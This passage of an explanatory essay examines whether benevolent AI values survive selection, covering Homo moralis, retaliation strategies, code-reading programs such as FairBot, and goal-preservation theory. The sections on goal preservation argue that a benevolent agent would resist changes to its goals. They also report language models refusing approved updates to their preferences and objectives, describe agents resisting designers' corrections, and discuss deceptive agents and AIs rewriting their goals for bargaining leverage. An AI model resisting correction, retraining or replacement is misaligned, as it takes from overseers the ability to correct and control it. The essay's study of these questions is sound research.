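(1 − r) × (payoff of y against x) + r × (payoff of y against y).

This is what *Homo moralis* maximizes when κ = r. The residents already play the strategy that would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can earn more by playing another.

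Assortment can arise without anyone recognizing anyone else's goals. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, business students form partnerships after graduating. Classes have 100 students, half of all partnerships are between classmates, and a new ethics course changes the values of 40 students in one class. Assortment is then about 0.2, the threshold for cooperation in the running example. The theory also predicts that the same person will be more moral within the family, where assortment is high, than in an anonymous market.

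*Homo moralis* isn't benevolent in the usual sense, because its utility doesn't include the partner's payoff. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a game in which two players earn nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first action earns 2 and the other earns 1. In their example, a visitor arrives in a country where everyone picks the first action. A fully Kantian visitor chooses at random, because that would be best if both players did it, and each citizen the visitor meets earns 1 on average. A selfish or altruistic visitor picks the second action, which earns each citizen 2, so the citizens would rather meet a selfish visitor than a Kantian one.

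### Homo moralis and its critics

*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the main theorem. In its game, two players choose how much effort to make, and the benefit depends mostly on the larger effort. With r = 0.5, each member of a *Homo moralis* population chooses an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. A newcomer who chooses 1.45 or 1.55 with equal probability can earn about 3.7512, so it can invade.

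Akdeniz and colleagues call this failure relatively minor and suggest a repair. The theorem holds if it covers only newcomers whose utility functions are concave, meaning roughly that they have a single peak. The original proof assumed this without making it a condition of the theorem.

Their more serious objection applies when players can take different roles. Suppose each player's benefit is four times the larger of the two efforts, and each player's cost is the square of their own effort. It is then wasteful for both to work hard. With r = 0.5 and a coin flip to decide who works harder, a *Homo moralis* population earns 5.5 on average, while altruists with α = 0.5 who enter it earn 6.5. In a population of such altruists, the residents earn 7.5 and *Homo moralis* newcomers earn 6.5.

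*Homo moralis* does badly because it gives weight to what would happen if both players made the same effort, though they don't. The player who could rest still works a little, which leaves it worse off and doesn't help its partner. An altruist instead considers what its partner will actually receive.

Altruists don't always win, though. Alger's review describes a stag hunt in which each player earns 1 by hunting hare, or more by hunting stag if the other does too. Altruists can get stuck in an equilibrium where they hunt stag only some of the time, and newcomers who always hunt stag then do better than they do. *Homo moralis* resists invasion in this game. So which values survive depends on the game and on which equilibria players can reach.

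The donation game avoids this dispute because both types cooperate under the same condition. But it also hides how much benevolence selection allows, because with only one benefit and one cost, agents with α = 0.3 and α = 1 behave identically in a single round. If costs and benefits vary between encounters, selection can act on the difference between them. Akdeniz and colleagues note that in simple encounters where one individual can help another, the degree of altruism that evolves equals the degree of assortment.

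Suppose r = 0.3 and an agent can give up 1 point to provide a benefit of 2. A fully impartial agent (α = 1) helps because the benefit exceeds its loss. But on average only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of the benefit goes to agents with the same values, so those values lose 0.4. An agent with α = 0.3 refuses this trade and helps only when the benefit is more than 3.3 times its loss. Fully impartial values are at a disadvantage in such encounters unless r = 1.

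Even this limited altruism requires help to be more concentrated among similar agents than competition is. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that the advantage cancels out if agents compete mainly with those they help. For example, copies of a helpful model gain little from assisting one another if they are also one another's main rivals for computing power.

### When others can see an agent's values

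Visible values can change how partners behave. Alger's example is fishing in a common lake, where one player's catch leaves less for the other. Two players who care only about their own payoffs each make an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful player, who gives the other's payoff a weight of −0.5, fishes harder. A selfish partner who can see this cuts back, and the spiteful player earns about 16.02, so spite can invade a selfish population.

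The opposite happens in teamwork, where one player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. Partners can rely on a visibly altruistic player to work hard, so they work harder too. The stable weight on others' welfare is above r in such games and below r in games like fishing. The stable weight equals r in games where one player's effort doesn't change the other's return on effort.

The donation game is of this last kind, since helping always lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5. If r = 0, an agent gains nothing by showing a selfish partner that it is benevolent, because the partner still does better by defecting.

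Agents whose goals depend on the partner's goals can do better by cooperating with those who share their values and defecting against everyone else. If a few such agents enter a population of defectors and recognize one another, they earn 4 together and lose nothing to the defectors. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) finds that mutual defection is stable when nobody can observe preferences, but that these "secret handshake" newcomers can upset it once preferences are partly observable.

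Partner choice also helps unconditional altruists. Wang and Wu study agents who can leave their partners whenever two of them would prefer each other. An agent with α = 1 who is matched with a defector sees a total payoff of 4. Two such agents would see a total of 8 if they paired up, so they leave their defectors for each other. They then earn 4 each, while the defectors earn nothing from one another.

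Wang and Wu nevertheless find that these agents suffer from "excessive benevolence" in other games. Suppose two players can reach the highest possible total, 8, only if one works and earns 1 while the other rests and earns 7. An agent with α = 1 is willing to do all the work, because no other arrangement produces a higher total. A selfish partner can therefore take the 7 every time.

Two other kinds of values avoid this problem. Agents with the first kind put the highest total first but then seek the largest share for themselves, so they leave partners who always take the better role. Agents with the second kind, which Wang and Wu call "parochial", care about the total only when both partners share these values. When agents can't observe one another's values, only the second kind is sure to do at least as well as any rival in every game. Selection for partner choice can therefore protect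 generosity within a group while removing concern for outsiders.

### When unconditional AI wears away cooperative values

An AI that always cooperates could undermine the human values that created demand for it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if their partner does. People can't see each other's preferences, but they can see which AI their partner has chosen.

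In their numerical example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Without AI, conditional cooperators trust one another enough to cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. The constrained AI lowers this threshold to one sixth, because choosing it proves that its user will cooperate.

If conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 70% of them adopt the constrained AI. Conditional cooperators then average 1.31 points, and selfish people average 2.12. Everyone would have earned 1 point without the AI, so both groups gain at first. But selfish people gain more, so their preferences spread. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards a sixth, at which point nobody wants the constrained AI.

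Letting people refuse certain partners can stop this decline. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the constrained AI and refuses anyone who doesn't, so even selfish people cooperate and both groups earn 3. Other equilibria still favour selfish people. The model is theoretical, and real preferences may not follow payoffs so closely. Still, it describes a case in which a benevolent designer would have reason to let its AI refuse some partners.

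### The moral case for never retaliating

Someone might accept all this and still think that an agent should never retaliate. When an agent refuses to help, its partner loses 5 points and the agent saves only 1, so every refusal does more harm than good in that round. Some refusals also punish partners who meant to help but failed by accident.

The argument succeeds against a defector who never changes. Retaliation achieves nothing there, and an agent that weighs everyone equally would help anyway.

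Retaliation secures cooperation from partners who respond to incentives, and this benefit has to be weighed against the harm. The table shows the two players' combined payoff per round in games that last ten rounds on average, with 1% errors. The innocent partner plays TFT, and the opportunist maximizes its own payoff.

| Agent's policy | With an innocent partner | With an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
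| ALLC | 7.88 | 4.00 |
| TFT | 7.32 | 7.88 |
| Generous TFT, forgiving 75% of defections | 7.85 | 7.91 |

Compared with unconditional cooperation (ALLC), strict tit-for-tat (TFT) loses 0.56 points a round with an innocent partner and gains 3.88 with an opportunist, so it does more good if more than about 13% of partners are opportunists. Generous TFT loses only 0.04 points a round with an innocent partner and still gives opportunists a reason to cooperate, so it does more good than ALLC even if only about 1% of partners are opportunists. Concern for innocent partners therefore strongly supports forgiving most defections but only weakly supports forgiving all of them.

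A Kantian defence of ALLC is harder to answer on its own terms. If both players follow the same policy, ALLC earns each of them 3.96 points a round, generous TFT 3.95 and strict TFT 3.66. An agent that asks only which of these policies would be best if everyone followed it therefore chooses ALLC, and sticks to it whatever its partners do. But this commitment to a rule can conflict with benevolence. Among opportunists, ALLC produces 4 points a round, while a more forgiving kind of reciprocity than TFT would produce 7.91.

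The case against retaliation is weakest when exploiting others lets defectors multiply. An agent may be free to sacrifice its own payoff, but here its generosity also harms the cooperators whom the defectors displace. Those cooperators have done nothing wrong, so concern for the innocent favours refusing to help the defectors. The agent can refuse without blaming a defector or wanting to punish it, and can limit its refusal to the period when helping would do greater harm to others.

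## Why a benevolent agent would try to keep its values

A benevolent agent can refuse to help defectors and still care about them. Suppose it understands how defectors displace unconditional cooperators, and can rewrite its goals as well as its conduct. It could make itself selfish, which might help its lineage last longer. Whether it would want to depends on how it judges the change.

### The goal-preservation argument

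Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their utility functions, which rank outcomes by how desirable they are. An agent that considers changing its goals can only use its current goals to compare the future with the change to the future without it. A future self with other goals would work towards something else, so the change usually looks like a loss. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that takes a suggestion from an arsonist, acquires the goal of burning books, and would then destroy what it used to value.

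The usual example of a benevolent agent is Gandhi. If someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can see that they would if he took it. He refuses even though he would be content with killing afterwards. A benevolent agent refuses to become selfish for the same reason. If it became selfish, it might earn more and be satisfied with the result, but it would help others less.

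*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and stresses that it applies only to final goals. Intelligent agents routinely change their subgoals as they learn more. If an agent's final goal is other people's welfare, "help every partner" is only a subgoal, so goal-content integrity gives it no reason to keep playing ALLC.

Greater intelligence doesn't weaken the argument. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips and wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips. The argument therefore applies to bad goals as well as good ones, and doesn't show that benevolence is correct.

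Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent may have preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. It may discard a part of its goals that it rarely uses, to save storage space. It may also change its goals to influence other agents that can see them, for example so that they trust it to keep a bargain.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument in mathematical form. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a factor γ. At step t, the agent values a plan at

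E[u(t) + γ·u(t+1) + γ²·u(t+2) + …].

The formula doesn't specify whether the agent scores a future step with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It also doesn't specify whether the agent predicts its future actions from its present policy or from the policy it will have after modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts its actions from | Attitude to changing itself |
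|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Wants to |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Avoids harmful changes |

A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. For example, an agent rewarded for winning at chess finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function. It sets its utility to 1 whatever happens, and then only has to stop anyone from reversing the change. A hedonistic benevolent agent would similarly change its utility function to count every outcome as perfect welfare, and would then have no reason to help anyone.

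An ignorant agent could become a defector by accident. If it considers replacing its program with ALLD, it predicts that it will keep helping either way, so it values both options equally.

Suppose a realistic agent values the total payoff to itself and its partner, and the partner always cooperates. The agent foresees that becoming a defector would reduce that total from 8 points a round to 4, so it keeps its present policy.

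Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is equally good by its original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain won't change its utility function. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

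The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent chooses optimally and knows which of its actions would modify it, and how.
- Nobody else modifies it.
- Its utility and its beliefs about the world don't depend on the modifications themselves, so other agents can react to what it does but not to what it wants.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. An agent might adopt a policy under which it would behave badly in other situations, if it expects never to reach them.

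Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers specify a realistic agent's goals wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct those goals. A benevolent agent with a mistaken idea of welfare would also resist correction, unless its goals already gave weight to the possibility that its designers understand welfare better than it does.

### Three options, judged by benevolent values

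A realistic benevolent agent that worries about displacement has three main options. It can keep its values and continue playing ALLC, keep its values but switch to a conditional policy such as TFT, or adopt selfish values. The table shows the two players' combined payoff over ten rounds without mistakes, for an agent that weighs both players equally. The selfish agent, like the opportunist, knows its partner's strategy and plays the best reply to it.

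| Partner | Keep values, play ALLC | Keep values, play TFT | Adopt selfish values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| TFT | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Opportunist | 40 | 80 | 0 to 80 |
| ALLD | 40 | 4 | 0 |

Two selfish players might defect throughout or sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, so each player's total could be anything from 0 to 80. If the four kinds of partner are equally common, the average totals are 60 for ALLC, 61 for TFT, and between 30 and 50 for selfish values.

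Selfish values never do better than TFT in the table, and the reason is general. A benevolent agent can use any policy that a selfish agent would use, including retaliation, as well as policies that a selfish agent would reject. It picks whichever does the most good. Becoming selfish would give it no new policies and would make it choose by a worse standard. The exception is when other agents respond directly to its values.

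TFT's lead over ALLC is tiny here because TFT refuses to help committed defectors, which loses 36 points per game. The difference is larger when selection acts. Suppose a population consists of 100 copies of one agent, all choosing the same option, and a lone defector occasionally arrives. The table shows the expected payoff per member per round after each invasion has ended, assuming ten-round games and the same selection strength as before.

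| Option | Before any invasion | After one | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep values, play ALLC | 4 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| Keep values, forgive 3/4 of defections | 4 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Keep values, forgive 1/3 of defections | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adopt selfish values | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

ALLC, the policy of always cooperating, collapses because a lone defector has about a 65% chance of taking over the population. The chance is about 3% if the residents forgive three quarters of defections, because defectors earn more than the residents once there are ten of them. It is practically zero if the residents forgive only a third. When 1% of moves go wrong, a population with this stricter policy averages 3.90 points a round, only 0.06 less than one playing ALLC.

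A benevolent agent that knows the theory also has a reason to stay ready to retaliate while defectors are absent, and staying ready prevents neutral drift towards ALLC.

The conditional policy works only if the agent can carry it out and others believe it will. Helping a defector always adds 4 points to the pair's total, so an impartial agent will be tempted to give in. If opportunists keep defecting because they wrongly expect the agent to give in, a ten-round game with an opportunist yields 4 points instead of 80. TFT's average across the four kinds of partner then falls from 61 to 42, well below ALLC's 60. An agent may therefore need some way to commit itself to the policy.

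### Survival as a means

None of this requires the agent to value survival for its own sake. Bostrom argues that an agent with goals for the future usually has a reason to stay around to pursue them. For software that can easily copy itself or switch bodies, he thinks preserving goals matters more than preserving any particular copy. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an AI might even accept its own destruction if a more capable AI shared its goals.

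A benevolent agent that adds 4 points a round to others' welfare should welcome a replacement that has the same values and would add 6, but it has a reason to object to a selfish replacement that would add nothing. Becoming selfish to survive would defeat the purpose, because the agent would no longer pursue the goal that made survival worthwhile.

Survival can also help one of an agent's goals while harming another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one goal without serving the agent's final goals taken together. A benevolent agent might help its users by staying online, but to do so it might use electricity that a hospital needs more.

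Displacement isn't always a disaster by benevolent standards. Agents that help their own kind and exploit everyone else can displace ALLC, but once they have taken over, they earn 4 points each, just as the ALLC players did. An agent that cares only about total welfare then has little reason to regret being replaced. It would have more reason to worry about anyone the new population still exploits, such as people.

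### If the goal is to act kindly

An agent might want to act kindly rather than to bring about welfare. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 for each round it helps and 0 for each round it refuses, regardless of anyone's welfare. Over ten rounds against ALLD, it scores 10 by playing ALLC and 1 by playing TFT. Everitt and colleagues' framework allows such goals because utility can depend on the agent's own actions.

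This agent might still refuse to help if one refusal now would allow it to perform many kind acts later. It loses 1 immediately by refusing, and all the kindness it could show in later rounds is worth at most γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, this maximum is 9, so the agent may accept a conditional policy in order to remain in a position to help. If γ is 0.5 or less, later kindness cannot outweigh a refusal now. An agent that treats "never refuse anyone" as an absolute rule also won't refuse, whatever its γ.

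Such an agent keeps both its values and ALLC, and accepts being displaced. This isn't a mistake by its own standard, because the alternative would require it to act unkindly. The goal-preservation argument therefore doesn't guarantee that benevolent values will last, since a population could die out, and its values with it, even if every member kept them.

If its rule forbids only its own refusals, such an agent could still protect itself by letting a platform choose its partners.

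### How small changes can erode values

Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer. In a variant of the example, someone offers him a large sum for charity if he takes a pill that makes him only slightly more willing to kill. He might accept, since the money would save lives and he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. He would then be slightly less opposed to killing when he considered the next pill.

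For example, suppose an agent in the donation game gives its partner's payoff a weight of α and can lower α in small steps, getting a small benefit such as faster computation for each step. Helping is worth 5α − 1 to the agent in each round, so it would need at least that much per round to stop helping.

| Weight α | Gain needed to stop helping, per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2 |
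| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 0.05 |

In single-round games with these payoffs, lowering α in steps from 1 to 0.21 doesn't change what the agent does, so even a tiny benefit would make each step look worthwhile. The next step would end the help and reduce the pair's combined payoff by 4 points a round, but an agent with α at 0.21 would count that as a loss of only 0.05.

A realistic agent would foresee this, because it predicts its later changes and judges all of them by its original values. It could refuse the first step, or accept a few and commit itself to a limit. Its values would therefore erode only if its foresight or self-knowledge failed. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions will modify it, and they leave the problem of learning this from experience to further work.

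Small errors can also accumulate. If each revision of an agent has a 1% chance of damaging its values without the agent noticing, the chance of at least one such error in 100 revisions is about 63%. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes an AI that first improves itself haphazardly, making changes that are net improvements but may alter its values. Its values become permanent only when it can guarantee the effects of its changes, and by then they may differ from the ones it started with.

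Bostrom's point that storing values uses resources suggests another way an agent could lose some of its benevolence. Suppose an agent meets a certain kind of partner once in 1,000 rounds, and would lose 4 points of welfare at each meeting if it stopped caring about such partners. The expected loss is 0.004 points a round. If deleting that concern frees resources worth 0.01 points a round, the agent should delete it. But if such partners later become common, the agent will lack the concern that would have led it to start caring about them again.

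### Do language models protect their values?

The argument assumes that an agent has definite goals and uses them to judge changes to itself. Language models may not work this way. Two experiments from late 2026 tested what language models do when someone lets them change their own instructions or asks them to approve new goals.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models released in 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts. Each started with an empty prompt, wrote drafts, tried them in test conversations, and then either adopted a new version or declared it was finished. One instruction set no goal, another asked for a better version of the model, and a third asked for a happier one. Each model had three runs under each instruction, 54 in all, and most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

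The models differed in how readily they changed themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its own drafts and stopped by itself in all nine runs, usually within three versions. GPT-4o rejected 4% and stopped by itself in only one run. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's other runs continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model. But in 22 of the 54 runs, later versions of the prompt dropped the wording for at least one of four values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had included. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The values whose wording disappeared included helpfulness.

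The assigned goal also affected how often the prompts mentioned other people's needs. On average, 99% of the prompts that models wrote to improve themselves mentioned the user, compared with 31% of those they wrote to make themselves happier.

This apparent erosion may be only a change of wording. The models' weights, the numbers they learn in training, stayed the same, so a model could stop mentioning helpfulness and remain helpful. When Stroganov asked the models about their values without any rewriting, all five that were still available gave answers closer to their own final prompts than to other models'. The study measured the prompts' content, not the models' behavior, and had only three runs per condition.

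The models were also poor judges of their own changes. Stroganov had models compare answers produced with an older prompt and with the newer one that replaced it, without telling them which was which. In 20 comparisons, GPT-4o never showed a consistent preference for either. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer eight times and the newer one's three times. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, no model considered whether chance might explain an apparent improvement. An agent like this could damage its values while believing it was improving them.

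Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked models more directly. They told each of five open-weight models that it was running a record-checking system, which was due for an update that needed the model's approval. The update would replace the model's objective, preferences or weights, and the replacement would do the job equally well. Each model answered each question 64 times. gpt-oss-120b seldom gave a decision. The table shows how often the other four refused.

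| Model | New objective | New preferences | New weights | New preferences, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 97% | 100% | 47% | 20% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31% | 94% | 64% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 98% | 62% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72% | 100% | 38% | 51% |

All four protected their preferences more than their weights, as we would expect if Bostrom is right that goals matter more to software than survival does. But they were far less consistent about their objective, which is closer to what he means by a final goal.

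The last column shows how easily this attitude can change. Hao and Ho trained versions of the models on 1,200 short dialogues in which the model described itself as its whole family of related models. The dialogues contained no preferences or value judgments, yet all four models became much more willing to accept new preferences. If a model refused new preferences because of its present ones, a new description of what "I" means shouldn't have made so much difference.

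Hao and Ho also asked the untrained models to approve being shut down and replaced by another system. They approved 47% of the time when the other system was identical and 58% of the time when it had different goals and preferences. An agent that wanted its goals to continue should have favoured the identical system. The reversal came mainly from Muse, which approved 16% of the time when the system was identical and 93% of the time when it was different.

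When the models configured their own successors, they kept their present preferences about 98% of the time. This may not support the goal-preservation argument, because gpt-oss and Muse also usually kept the existing preferences when they configured a successor for an unrelated system, in 98% and 88% of their answers. They may have favoured leaving settings as they were. The scenarios were also hypothetical and never specified the old and new preferences, so the models couldn't judge whether a change would do good or harm. A closer test of the Gandhi example would give a model clearly benevolent goals and offer it clearly selfish ones.

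## When being readable by others gives a reason to change

The argument that a benevolent agent will keep its values assumes that other agents react only to what it does. This assumption can fail for software agents, because others may be able to read their code, instructions or published rules before deciding how to treat them. An agent's goals then affect the world even when it does nothing, so changing those goals can help it achieve the ones it started with.

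### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how programs that can read each other can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to me, cooperate; otherwise, defect." In the running example, both earn 4. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching.

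Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In the donation game that minimum is 0, so reading code can make an unfair split of 4.5 and 1.5 just as stable as an equal one.

The identity test is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other.

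### FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that respond to what the other program would do, regardless of how its code is written. CooperateBot, their version of ALLC, always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it.

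FairBot deals with CooperateBot in three steps:

1. It reads CooperateBot's code and searches for a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot.
2. The code returns "cooperate" whatever the input, so a very short proof exists.
3. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and both earn 4.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The FairBots' code guarantees that both cooperate if a proof of mutual cooperation exists. Such a proof therefore does exist, and both programs find it.

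PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second because it would cooperate with DefectBot too, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate.

| Payoff to | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
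|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

CooperateBot can drift into a population of FairBots, just as ALLC drifts into a TFT population when there are no mistakes. If CooperateBots make up a share x of the population, a DefectBot earns 5x, which beats the residents' 4 only when x is above 80%. A PrudentBot earns 5x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + x, which beats 4 whenever there are any CooperateBots. Readable code therefore exposes unconditional cooperators to agents that exploit them but cooperate with everyone else. These agents displace the unconditional cooperators, and the rest of the population keeps cooperating.

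To cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot, PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent would treat DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this type can't do both if it considers only how its opponent would treat the program itself. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because of how CooperateBot would treat a third party.

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend exploiting CooperateBot. Someone with a cold could "repay" the virus for not making them sicker by going out and infecting their friends. Nobody feels obliged to do this, although the virus is in effect an unconditional cooperator. They add, however, that someone who cared about viruses nearly as much as about friends would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither is a benevolent program that meets CooperateBot. Cooperating produces a total of 8 and defecting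 produces 4, so an agent that weighs both players equally has no reason to defect as PrudentBot does.

Giving others the benefit of the doubt can also leave a program open to exploitation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Against a version of FairBot with the same limit on proof length, it always cooperates while FairBot defects. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so their searches for a proof must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its partner cooperates when the partner actually defects, which is impossible in a sound proof system. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects by default and the trusting program cooperates by default.

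### Agents that protect unconditional cooperators

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* tested nine strategies, written in ordinary English, for deciding whether to share a sum with each recipient or keep it all. A language model read both players' strategies and worked out each decision. Four strategies kept the whole sum when the recipient was the unconditional sharer, though three of those four shared with other cooperative strategies. The unconditional sharer came eighth, ahead only of the strategy that never shared. Some agents may instead choose to defend a helper whose strategy they can read.

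One strategy, "Chivalry", shared with a recipient only if that recipient would share with an unconditional sharer, so it refused only the four strategies that exploited unconditional sharers. In the running example, an exploiter gains 1 from each ALLC player it defects against and loses 5 for each protector that stops helping it. It therefore has a net gain only if ALLC players outnumber protectors by more than five to one. Another strategy, "Cooperation coalition", punished unconditional sharers because their sharing helps defectors. The two strategies refused to share with each other, so a community whose members can read each other's rules still has to decide whether to protect unconditional sharers or exclude them.

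### Language models that write readable programs

The proof-based programs are mathematical constructions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could play this kind of game with ordinary Python code.

The researchers first checked whether models could read strategies. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

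Agents running on Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's source code as an input. After every match of the main experiment, both agents saw the history and the opponent's last program, and wrote new ones. Each pairing lasted ten matches, and the researchers repeated it ten times. There were three types of agent:

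- **Payoff maximizers** had instructions to get the highest score they could.
- **Cooperative payoff maximizers** also had to be as cooperative as possible and avoid deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves against exploitation.
- **Deceptive payoff maximizers** could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, including through the way they wrote their code.

They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

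All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but didn't do much better than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximizers eliminated both cooperative and deceptive agents, whatever the starting mix. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, all cooperative agents or all deceptive agents, and the starting shares determined which one the population reached.

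A cooperative objective can therefore survive selection among agents that read each other's code, but it did so in only one of the two games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that reciprocity is easy to program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where tit-for-tat takes a few lines of code, and much harder in a grid game. The agents' cooperation was also conditional, since their instructions allowed self-defence. An agent told to help unconditionally would have been closer to CooperateBot.

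The study is weaker evidence about readability itself. Programs used their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when agents relied on what had happened in earlier matches. The study also had no comparison group with hidden code, so ordinary repetition might explain much of the cooperation.

### Rewriting goals to bargain better

These agents change their programs while their instructions stay fixed. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI might also rewrite its goals. They expect this mainly when the AI believes the change would serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

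Miller and colleagues answer the objection that an AI could keep its old goals and simply act on the new ones when doing so serves the old ones better. In their example, a gunman with a brain scanner will shoot his victim unless the victim's values change. Acting differently won't help the victim, because the gunman responds to the values themselves.

Less exotic cases involve promises and threats. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, and if she foresees this, she has no reason to treat it well. Threats fail in the same way when carrying them out would leave the AI worse off. An AI that visibly changed its goals so that it hated breaking its word would get better treatment. Repeated dealings can also make promises credible, but Miller and colleagues think reputation would matter less for an AI that can change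 its goals, because it could cheat someone and then regain trust by rewriting itself.

Blackmail is a particular problem for benevolent agents, because a blackmailer can threaten anyone they care about. Suppose a blackmailer demands resources that could do 10 units of good, and threatens to do 100 units of harm if refused. An agent that cares only about results will pay. If blackmailers can see that an agent can't bring itself to pay, those who only want the resources have no reason to threaten it. Some may carry out their threats anyway, so becoming such an agent does more good than harm only if fewer than one in ten would do this.

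### Parfit and Gauthier

Philosophers discussed the same problem before anyone applied it to AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to hurt the man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and the robber can see that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, even though it makes the man act irrationally.

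Parfit also describes a driver stranded in a desert who promises a stranger a reward for a lift home. The driver can't lie convincingly, and both know that paying won't benefit him once he is home, so the stranger leaves him there. A benevolent driver might have the same trouble, because caring about everyone equally doesn't guarantee that he'll keep his promises. Once home, he might think the money would do more good for someone poorer than the stranger, and a stranger who could read his values would foresee this.

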